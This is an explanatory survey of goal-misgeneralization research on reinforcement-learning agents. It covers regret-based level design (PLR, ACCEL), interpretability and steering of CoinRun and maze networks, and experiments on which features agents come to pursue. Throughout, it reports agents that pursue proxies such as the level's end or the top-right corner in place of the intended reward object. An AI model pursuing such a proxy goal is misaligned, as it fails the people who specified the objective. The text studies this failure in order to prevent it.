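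Write G(π; Λ) for the average regret of policy π over a mix of levels Λ. Minimax expected regret asks for the policy that minimizes regret under the mix that is worst for it:

minimize over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

One can picture this as a game between the agent and an adversary, a program that chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret. With a fixed mix of levels, a wrong policy's loss in distinguishing levels is weighted by their share, α. The adversary can make every training level a distinguishing one, so that the loss counts in full.

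Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment contains. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of the optimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Deployment is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε, regardless of the share α.

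This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary has chosen them. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the theorem gives no protection against the proxy.
- The reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in such rare cases.
- The adversary finds the worst mix. If it falls short by some amount, the bound on the agent's loss grows in proportion.
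- The policy observes the whole level. The grid-world agents do, but a CoinRun agent sees only its surroundings.

When the agent can't see everything, two levels may look alike but need different actions, so no policy can avoid regret in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can stall learning. Once the agent has reached its regret bound on all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further, so the agent might never improve in other levels where it could still do better.

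Choosing levels with low return instead of high regret works badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, and for most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable. No agent can earn reward in a maze where walls surround the cheese, so such a maze has the lowest possible return but zero regret. The agents in this test did not even learn to play the usual levels.

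### How PLR and ACCEL find distinguishing levels

Researchers call the practical version of this game unsupervised environment design. Both methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested keep a store of 4,096 levels.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and alternates between searching and training. In a search round, it draws new levels from the original mix and has the agent play them to estimate its regret, but doesn't train on them. In a training round, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. If the cheese has been moved in 1% of new levels, a batch of 256 contains two or three of these levels. A corner-seeking mouse does badly on them, so they stay in the store and return in later training rounds.

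PLR can repeat distinguishing levels but can't make more of them. Adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels (ACCEL) also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training, with 12 small edits to each. In the main experiments, an edit in Cheese in the Corner could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a single level with moved cheese, but it could not create such a level from a usual one.

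Both methods also need the best possible return to calculate regret. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) points out that this return is rarely available, because finding it requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked around this in two ways. The ordinary estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. The "oracle" calculates the true maximum with an algorithm written for each game. For the cheese games it finds the shortest path, and for Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

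### Where regret-based training worked

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method was robust with 1% of levels changed, and some with less, while domain randomization needed about 10%. The adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix, as the theory predicts. But most regret-based methods also failed below some share, because an adversary that draws on a random mix must find a distinguishing level before it can repeat one.

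ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust method. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of changed levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to one in 100,000. In the cheese games, with one new level per parallel copy of the game in each search round, that is only about 16 changed levels drawn from the mix in all of training. Domain randomization had failed in Cheese in the Corner with about 15,600 changed levels.

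This result also weakens one of the hypotheses above. ACCEL's edits didn't move the cheese, so the agent would have seen moved cheese in at most about 16 squares, but it did well in test levels where the cheese could be anywhere. The network can evidently apply what it learns about some squares to many others, if training uses the few levels with moved cheese often enough.

Other versions of ACCEL suggest that the copying matters. In one version, the last edit reset each copy to a usual or changed level in the original proportions, so most copies of a changed level became usual again. That version did worse than the main one, and a version that did this only some of the time performed roughly in between.

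In the cheese games, the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes per run, against 40 for domain randomization, because their search rounds use computing time without training the agent. Both used the same number of training steps. But doubling the steps for domain randomization would only double the number of changed levels the agent trains on, which is a small gain when the share of changed levels is too low by a factor of ten or more.

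### Where the regret estimates failed

The ordinary estimate of regret is zero in any level where the agent has never received a reward, because its highest return there is zero. A level where the agent always pursues the wrong goal therefore looks the same as an unsolvable level, and the adversary drops it. The method depends on the agent succeeding in such a level at least once, perhaps by accident.

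The agent is less likely to succeed by chance in Keys and Chests, because the changed levels have so few chests and it must open them all quickly. Its highest return stays well below the true maximum, so the estimate understates regret in the levels that could correct the agent. With this estimate, the adversary no longer favoured distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. It also did worse than PLR, apparently because editing levels gave it more freedom to follow the misleading estimates. ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it used the oracle, so the estimate caused the failure.

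Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and propose a replacement that did better in their experiments. They aimed to improve general performance in new levels, which is a different measure from whether an agent pursues the right object.

Some researchers avoid estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, which favours those that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. A mouse that always goes to the corner and never touches the cheese never solves the level, so this method might have the same weakness here. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their work in 2025, nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization.

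### The kind of variety that matters

Langosco and colleagues concluded from their CoinRun agents that varied layouts were not enough and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". A comparison between two versions of ACCEL shows what sort. Both started from training mixes with no changed levels. The main version could alter walls and starting points indefinitely, but it could not produce a level that separated the object from its correlate, so the adversary had nothing to correct the agent with. The second version made 11 edits of the same kind to each level, then one that could separate the two. In Cheese in the Corner, this last edit moved the cheese to a random place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the second version prevented goal misgeneralization.

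Levels that separate the object from its correlate shouldn't entirely replace the usual ones, though. In Keys and Chests, agents that trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did poorly when keys were scarce, because they had never played such levels.

The successful version of ACCEL also depended on its designers giving it an edit that moves the cheese. They didn't have to specify that the corner was the proxy, because the regret estimates were enough to pick out the useful levels. But in a game with thousands of features, a designer may not think to vary the one that separates the goal from its proxy.

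## What the trained networks respond to

Success rates show where an agent ends up, but not what in the image it responds to. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin may be heading for the end wall, or it may move right whatever is in front of it. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups looked inside the trained networks to find out. They measured what raised the critic's estimates, traced which parts of the network responded to the coin or the cheese, and edited the networks to see how the behaviour changed.

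### The critic and the end wall

In the Langosco CoinRun agents, the actor and the critic share most of their layers. A shared network processes the image, and two smaller networks on top of it produce the actor's action probabilities and the critic's estimate of future reward.

To find out what raises the critic's estimate, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

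They also made attribution maps, which show how much the estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This evidence is weaker because the maps sometimes showed saws raising the estimate, which makes little sense because saws kill the character. The team therefore considered only the size of each influence, not its direction. From the maps alone, they conclude that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, though the coin may matter somewhat.

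The same team had found that their agent took a visible coin slightly more often than an invisible one. So even if the coin has no effect on the critic, it may have a small effect on the actor.

### Running through the wall

In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right, although an agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The true rate of stopping is therefore probably below 3%.

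The critic and the actor had learned different correlates. The critic's estimate depended on the wall, while the actor moved right. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The critic and the actor can respond to different features because they produce different outputs. The critic has to output a number that rises as the reward gets closer, so it needs some sign that the end is near, and the wall is a large and reliable one. The actor only has to choose the next move. Going right and jumping when something is in the way works equally well at any distance from the reward, so the actor's choice doesn't have to depend on the wall.

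Training doesn't force the actor and the critic to agree, because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimate to select actions. Taking the coin also ended every successful training episode, so the actor never had to choose between stopping at the wall and going on.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the general point, reporting that actors and critics with separate networks specialize in different kinds of information. The actor did better with extra training that favoured information common to all levels. In the Langosco agents, the actor and critic share layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that shared layers can become good at predicting returns but poor at improving the policy, or the other way round. Since the actor and critic receive the same information from the shared layers, the disagreement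 between them in CoinRun must arise in the layers above.

Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation, which suggests that correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the actor. Their experiment doesn't test this, because their critic was wrong too.

The pictures beyond the permeable wall were unlike anything in training, so the agent may have been following the open path ahead rather than the direction "right". A level that runs from right to left would help to distinguish these explanations.

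### A coin detector in an agent that runs past coins

In an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They then looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to one kind of thing. One feature responded to saws, others to enemies, and one to coins. The coin feature seems at first to contradict the finding that the coin makes no difference to the critic.

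The team also estimated how much each feature added to the critic's predicted chance of success, and coins usually raised it. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The coin feature responded, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

This network therefore had something like a coin detector, and the critic apparently used it. But when Langosco's team later tested the same network in levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin to the end of the level, as their own agents did, so a network can evidently detect an object without pursuing it.

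Hilton and colleagues had already explained that their method can't separate the coin from the wall because both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with the same result. As long as the two always appear together, the sizes of their contributions are little help in predicting what would happen if someone moved them apart.

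The coin feature also responded strongly when a small square in the top-left of the picture was white. The original game paints this square to show the character's horizontal speed, and white means running right at full speed.

Hilton and colleagues had stronger evidence for some of the other features, which they tested by editing the network. They did not do this for the coin. When they removed the network's response to saws, the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. Removing a feature for enemies moving left had a similarly specific effect. These edits were incomplete, however. The original network lost 32.20% of levels to saws when the saws were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

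### Readable features and varied levels

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which deals with objects and their locations. CoinRun's generator varies where objects are from level to level. This match led them to their diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features for one level of abstraction, such as objects, when its training levels vary enough in that respect, and not otherwise.

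To test it, they trained two networks for each of several numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then judged whether eight features in each network were interpretable. On average across networks and judges, 20% of the features were interpretable with 100 training levels and about 84% with 100,000. The share of new levels that the networks completed rose from about 63% to 99%.

The increase was uneven, since only about 14% of features were interpretable with 1,000 levels. The judging was also subjective. The researchers could partly guess the number of training levels from the graphs, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

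If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain how a network can have a coin detector and still run past coins. Varied layouts push the network to recognize objects, because it must respond to saws and enemies wherever they are, and this can make the network easier to interpret. But in these layouts the coin was always at the end of the level, so training gave the network no reason to treat the two differently and left its goal unsettled.

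### Problems with reading the features after the coin moves

In 2021, Langosco's team applied Hilton's tools to levels with randomly placed coins. The coin generally stopped contributing positively to the critic's estimate. No feature seemed to detect only coins any more, and some features that detected coins also detected saws or coloured ground. The team considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

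Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the analysis. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the new levels came from the Procgen version. That version lacks the squares that show speed, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed.

The team had also used the new levels both to select the most important features and to measure their contributions. The old coin feature might still have contributed, but too weakly to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the features in ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions in the new ones.

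A fall in the coin's contribution is also ambiguous. The early layers may respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers may give the same response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably some of both. He also warned against relying on the example pictures that illustrate each feature. These show the cases where the feature responds most strongly, so most of them may contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

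The team's comparison of 950 images, published in 2022, avoids most of these problems. It uses their own Procgen-trained network and compares the critic's output directly, so nobody has to choose or interpret features. It is the better evidence that the coin hardly affects the critic, but it doesn't show whether the network fails to detect the coin or detects it but doesn't use it.

### Which mazes send the mouse to the cheese

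In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a maze network that had trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. This network is harder to describe than the CoinRun agents. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The decision square is where these routes separate. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and removed those with no decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, which left 5,239.

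Someone who always guessed that the mouse would reach the cheese would be right in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model (a logistic regression) that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

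The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was longer. The distance to the corner was the most useful to the model, whose accuracy fell to 75.9% without it but stayed near 82% when only one of the other two was removed. Those two are closely correlated and each can largely stand in for the other, so removing only one has little effect even if they matter.

On the third distance, Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close, though they are less confident about this than about the effect of steps. The result is surprising because only the number of steps matters for a policy that maximizes discounted reward, and cheese two squares away behind a wall may take 20 steps to reach.

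Their results for other networks support that caution. They fitted the same model to 13 networks trained with cheese regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when either of the first two distances was greater. A greater straight-line distance from the decision square had the same effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

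The team left out two networks, one trained with the cheese in the corner square and one with it in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. It is reasonable to say that these two learned to go to the corner.

Mini and colleagues say that the main network pursues several goals depending on the context. The distances support the claim that context matters, since the mouse doesn't choose at random. It is less clear that the network has several goals, because a single rule such as "head for the top right, but take the cheese if it is close" would predict much the same choices. Neither description accounts well for the mazes in which the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

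### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese. A convolutional network turns the picture into a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel roughly keeps the layout of the picture, so a number in its top left depends mostly on what is in the top left of the maze. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 in all.

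The team watched these grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels in which high values follow it. These channels might still have no influence on what the mouse does, so the team replaced their values with values from another maze and let the network finish its calculation. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should change the mouse's behavior little when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and more when it isn't.

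Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

A broader measurement gave a weaker result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 chosen at random from the rest:

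| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters for the first group of channels and not for the second, as expected. But replacing the first group changes the probabilities noticeably even when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues admit that the figures are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. Averaging over the whole maze may also hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

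### Steering the mouse

If a high value in one of these channels marks the cheese, putting a high value elsewhere in the channel should attract the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues tested this by changing just one of 32,768 values, setting a number in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching place and ignored the real cheese.

The control was only partial. To measure it, the team removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the mouse would take each step of the direct route to a chosen square. They then took the geometric mean, so that long and short routes are comparable:

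score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i, and t is the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 after an edit to channel 55 and 0.695 after smaller edits to all 11 channels. If every step had the average probability, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without a detour about 1.3% of the time after the channel 55 edit and 2.6% after the smaller edits. It could still reach the square by a longer route.

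Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese besides these 11 channels. All the methods worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the network still tended to head for the corner even when the team moved the apparent location of the cheese.

The team also made larger edits. They recorded all 32,768 numbers with the mouse at its starting point, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activity at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese in tests on 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect.

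They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, from a maze they had altered so that an open path reached further into the corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. When they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared. This suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately.

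### Where the cheese is, or what the mouse is after

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. One reader of an earlier write-up objected that channel 55 might only encode where the cheese is. In that case, moving the channel's high value would give the network the wrong location for the cheese, and the mouse would go somewhere else even though its goal was unchanged.

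Several of the results fit this objection. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few mazes it doesn't. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place. Adding the vector changes nothing, which makes sense if the network already detects the cheese. If the vector made the mouse more strongly attracted to cheese, adding it should have had some effect.

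The researchers replied that by "motivation" they mean the part of the calculation that draws the mouse to a place that depends on the cheese, so a channel that supplies the location is part of the motivation. They also argued that any motivation in a network must be made up of simple operations like this one, which won't look like motivation individually.

Both sides can accept all of the measurements. The edits show that the network uses the cheese's location to choose actions, which is more than the coin detector in CoinRun showed, but they don't isolate anything that sets how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse. The top-right vector comes from a maze with a more accessible corner, so it may only make the network respond as if a path were open, although the team suggest that it raises the "priority" of going to the corner. To answer the objection, an edit would need to change how much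 the mouse pursues cheese without changing the information about the cheese's location.

### Channels for "up" and "right"

Later in 2023, a student project examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 was very active in the first maze and almost inactive in the second. Channel 73 showed the reverse pattern. These channels seem to indicate which way to go, while channels earlier in the network indicate where the cheese is.

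The direction channels reliably pointed to the cheese when it was near the top-right corner, as in training, but often pointed to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In mazes with the mouse at the decision square and strong activity in channel 73, the mouse went right about 98% of the time, whether or not the cheese was near the corner. Going right led to the cheese every time when it was near the corner, but only about a third of the time when it was elsewhere. The later layers used the signal in the same way even when the cheese was elsewhere and the signal was often wrong.

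The author then switched off channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up. With the channel off, it reached the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% normally. The channel therefore affects behaviour, but the failure may not be located there, because weakening any signal to go up would probably help in mazes like these.

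The information is also spread across many channels. In one maze where the mouse normally went to the cheese, it would still have gone there after the author switched off 16 of the most important channels, although its behaviour changed a good deal. The project didn't find out why the direction channels come to point to the corner. The author guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about the cheese, and that the researchers ended training once the mouse succeeded every time, before it had fully lost the first habit.

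### Colour or shape

Even when an agent clearly goes to an object, it may not be responding to the features we name the object by. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in mazes, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star. Colour affected its choice more than shape did, although anyone watching it in training would naturally have said that it had learned to find gems.

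*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a setting that allows many more comparisons of this kind. Its agents search 8-by-8 mazes for a goal object, which has one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 possible objects. Some mazes also contain a distractor that differs from the goal in both colour and shape and does not affect reward. Researchers can, for example, give an agent trained to find a red cross a choice between a red ring and a blue cross.

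## Whether agents learn the feature that best predicts reward

One summary of the CoinRun results is that an agent learns to pursue whichever feature is most strongly associated with reward in training. We can make this rule exact enough to test by considering each feature the network could respond to, such as the coin, the end wall or the direction "right", and measuring the share of training levels in which an agent that goes to it gets the reward. Under the rule, the trained agent will pursue the feature with the highest share, in new levels as well as in training.

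The agents' switch to the coin is the best evidence that they learn the feature that best predicts reward. When the coin was always at the end of the level, going to the coin and going to the end both always brought the reward. When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels, going to the coin still always worked, while going to the end worked in about 99% of levels, counting those where the agent touched the coin by accident. The agents then went for the coin far more often. That a difference of about one percentage point had this effect suggests that agents learn the better predictor.

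The mazes are much harder to fit to the rule. The table shows the same calculation for several of the experiments, assuming a skilled agent and counting only levels it can solve.

| Training levels | Object brings reward | Correlate brings reward | What the agents mostly pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | 100% | 100% | The end |
| CoinRun, 2% random coins | 100% | About 99% | The coin, much more often than before |
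| Cheese in the Corner, 1% changed | 100% | About 99% | The corner |
| Cheese in the Corner, 10% changed | 100% | About 91% | The cheese |
| Cheese on a Dish, 1% changed | 100% | About 99% | The cheese |

### When two features predict reward equally well

When the coin's position is fixed, the coin and going right predict reward equally well, so predictiveness alone can't determine which one agents learn. The agents still learned to go right across random seeds, which must have been due to their inductive bias.

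In a test similar to the one with the yellow gem and the star, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in mazes. The line's colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This figure comes from 102 trials, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and excludes cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

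In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found another explanation for these networks' apparent preference for colour over shape. They first noticed a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line.

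They therefore built a simpler game with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 1,000 new levels and recorded which of two objects it reached first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching the same object first on 80% of levels as a full preference.

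Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. A general preference for colour can't explain the difference, since neither line is yellow.

The explanation seems to lie in how the network receives colour. It receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in the red and green grids and absent from the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either the red grid or the green one. A green line looks just like the yellow line from training in the green grid, but quite different in the red grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that had learned to use the green grid went to the green line, and that those that had learned to use the red grid went to the gem.

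They then trained 100 new agents on a plain black background. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in whether they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Colour channels therefore explain a good part of the behaviour, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which looks more like a preference for lines and a weaker preference for green.

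The red and green grids predicted the reward equally well, and the choice between them was arbitrary, since it could change when the researchers repeated the same training with a new seed. When features are tied, nearly every agent can learn the same correlate, as in CoinRun, or the result can depend on the seed, as in the simplified maze.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents tended to follow shape more than colour when they chose between pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, so the preference for colour in Langosco's maze is not general. Being a cross had the strongest influence and being black the weakest, perhaps because the walls in these mazes are also black. The two experiments used different networks, image sizes and ways of drawing the objects, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. Each sequence of goals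 had only one training run, but the pattern held across many combinations of colours and shapes.

### When the object predicts reward slightly better

The rule that agents learn the feature that best predicts reward doesn't cover ties, so ties aren't evidence against it. Imperfect correlates are a more serious problem. Once the cheese sometimes appears outside the corner, it predicts reward better than the corner does, so agents should switch to the cheese. But Langosco and colleagues found that their mouse kept relying on the corner.

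One could defend the rule by noting that the cheese was still always near the top right in training, so the wider area never failed as a predictor.

This defence doesn't work for Cheese in the Corner, where the cheese could be anywhere in the changed levels. With 1% of levels changed, the cheese's advantage over the corner as a predictor of reward was about the same as the coin's advantage over the end of the level in CoinRun, but only the CoinRun agents improved greatly.

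Another defence of the rule is that agents learn the better predictor if they train for long enough. The long runs in Cheese on a Dish give this some support, because agents trained with 0.1% of levels changed did eventually stop failing. But this makes the rule much less useful, since training has to stop at some point and the rule doesn't include an estimate of how long is enough.

Extra dish grids made agents more likely to fail in Cheese on a Dish, even though the grids carried no new information and left the dish exactly as good a predictor of reward as before. If what agents learn depended only on how well each feature predicts reward, adding the grids should have made no difference.

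### Keys, chests and shields

Some correlates precede the reward and help cause it. Langosco and colleagues based the original Keys and Chests experiment on an idea by Matthew Barnett. It had the same basic rules as the later grid-world version. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This delayed its reward, which lowered its discounted return. The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests were still unopened.

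Whether the rule fits this result depends on the timescale over which we measure prediction, which the rule leaves unspecified. Opening a chest always brings immediate reward, while picking up a key brings none at that moment, so the chest is clearly the better predictor from one step to the next. Over a whole training episode, though, a skilled agent opens as many chests as it finds keys, so the number of keys predicts its total reward almost perfectly.

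A key is useful only if there is a chest left for it to open. In a level with 5 keys and 10 chests, every key lets the agent open one more chest, but in a level with 10 keys and 5 chests, only the first five do. Training levels had no surplus keys, so "collect every key" was a good policy there. Langosco et al. also suggest that keys may have been easier to learn to pursue because they gave the agent more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

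Shah's team found something similar in a grid world where an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Training episodes were short and full of monsters. In longer episodes the monsters eventually disappeared, but the agent kept collecting shields. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists several goals that would have worked about equally well in training, including "collect shields and apples" and "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples". The agent behaved as if it had learned the first of these, which is simpler.

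Keys and shields differ from the corner because they help the agent earn reward. An agent needs keys to open chests, whereas a mouse gains nothing from the corner itself. Calling them all "correlates" hides this difference, which is one reason to look beyond correlation.

### Why prediction is the wrong quantity for a policy

The critic's job is to predict reward, so for the critic the rule at least concerns the right quantity. The policy has a different job. In its basic form, an update to the policy looks like this:

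change in the policy ∝ ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make that action more probable. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much better the return is after that action than the policy's average return from the same situation. PPO also changes the policy according to differences in return between the actions it tries.

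This leads to several differences between a good predictor and a good guide to action.

Suppose levels with a blue background have fewer monsters. The background then predicts reward well, and the critic should learn to use it. But the agent's actions don't change the background. If the same moves are best in every level, the colour gives no action an advantage over the others, so training doesn't push the policy to respond to it. This may partly explain why the CoinRun critic came to depend on the end wall while the actor simply moved right.

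One feature can also predict reward better than another overall, even though following either would lead to the same action almost everywhere. At a junction where the cheese and the corner both lie to the right, turning right has a high advantage, and the update strengthens whatever parts of the network favoured that turn, whether they were responding to the cheese, the corner or both. Only junctions where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge can distinguish these possibilities, and a mouse may pass through very few such junctions.

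Even at such a junction, the agent has to try the better action before an update can favour it. A mouse that almost always turns towards the corner collects little evidence about what happens when it turns towards the cheese. An outside observer with a list of all the levels could work out that the cheese is the better predictor, but the training algorithm has only the episodes the agent played, and those depend partly on what the agent already does.

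The size of the loss matters as well as its frequency. Imagine two games in which a correlate fails in 1% of levels. In the first, an agent that follows the correlate when it fails misses a coin worth 10 points. In the second, it falls into a trap and loses 1,000 points. The average loss is 0.1 points per level in the first game and at least 10 in the second, so we expect training to correct the second agent much sooner.

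Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by return for much the same reason. In a non-distinguishing level, the two goals don't need to be correlated from moment to moment. In Keys and Chests, key pickups and chest openings happen at different times, but when keys are scarce, a policy that is good at one is approximately good at the other.

### Adding ease of learning

Whether an agent pursues a feature depends on more than how well the feature predicts reward. An agent is more likely to pursue a feature if following it earns more return than following the alternatives, if that difference appears often in training, and if the network can easily learn to use the feature. Langosco and colleagues similarly expected learned proxies to correlate with the intended objective in training and to tend to be easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because they provide more frequent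 feedback.

The best controlled evidence on ease of learning comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to give the right label to each example. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. These two properties usually vary together.

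Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which each example had two hidden features. The "core" feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature did so no more often than that. They mixed both features into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. They trained the networks on 3,200 examples. To measure the bias, they compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the best possible classifier would.

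When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they could prefer it even though it was less predictive and they had labels for every example, which contradicts the simple rule. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without nonlinear units.

The researchers also derived a formula for how the two properties trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of nonlinear unit. On their approximations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

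a × μ

where a is the strength of the feature's signal and μ measures its predictivity, as the distance between a class average and the dividing line in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less predictive feature should therefore have more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. This gives only the direction of the bias. The features' effects first differ in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so the formula is a poor guide to how large the bias will be.

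They found similar results with pictures. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square each gave evidence about the label, and a standard image network relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In another, networks trained to tell waterbirds from land birds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them rely more on the bird.

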